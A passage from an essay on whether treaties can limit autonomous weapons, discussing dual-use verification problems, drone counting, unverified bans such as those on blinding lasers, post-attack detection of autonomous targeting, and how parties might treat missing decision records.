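Sceptics doubt that states can limit software at all, and would restrict treaties to things that outsiders can see or count. Coe and Vaynman's theory partly supports them. It predicts that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) focuses on how easily others can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI is hard to limit because it is deeply integrated into both and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A program that recognises tanks, for example, is closely related to one that counts cars in a car park.

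On this view, a treaty might limit the number of large armed drones, the size of their warheads or the places where they may operate. Gubrud and Altmann accept that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew. They also think powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which a state would struggle to hide.

But counting works much better for uncrewed warships than for the Lapwing. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year, many of them in small workshops, and a rival could never count them all. Not all bans need verification, however. States have generally respected the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without an inspection system. But those weapons were easier to give up because they offered a much smaller advantage than a drone that keeps flying towards its target after losing its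 radio link.

A rival can also observe some autonomous behaviour without the owner's help. If it has jammed every radio link and the munitions still pick out one moving lorry after another, no operator is choosing the targets. The rival's engineers can then look for the targeting software in the wreckage, as Ukraine's did with the Russian V2U. This evidence comes only after an attack, but the owner reveals nothing beyond what the rival could learn from the battle.

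Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the agreement. The complaint is about arms control in general, but it would apply more strongly to autonomous weapons, because proof that no human decided on an attack will rarely be as clear as a photograph of a missile. The parties would need to agree in advance how to treat an army that cannot produce a record of the decision. For example, they might accept one lost record in 100 attacks but allow the other side to suspend the treaty if ten were lost.
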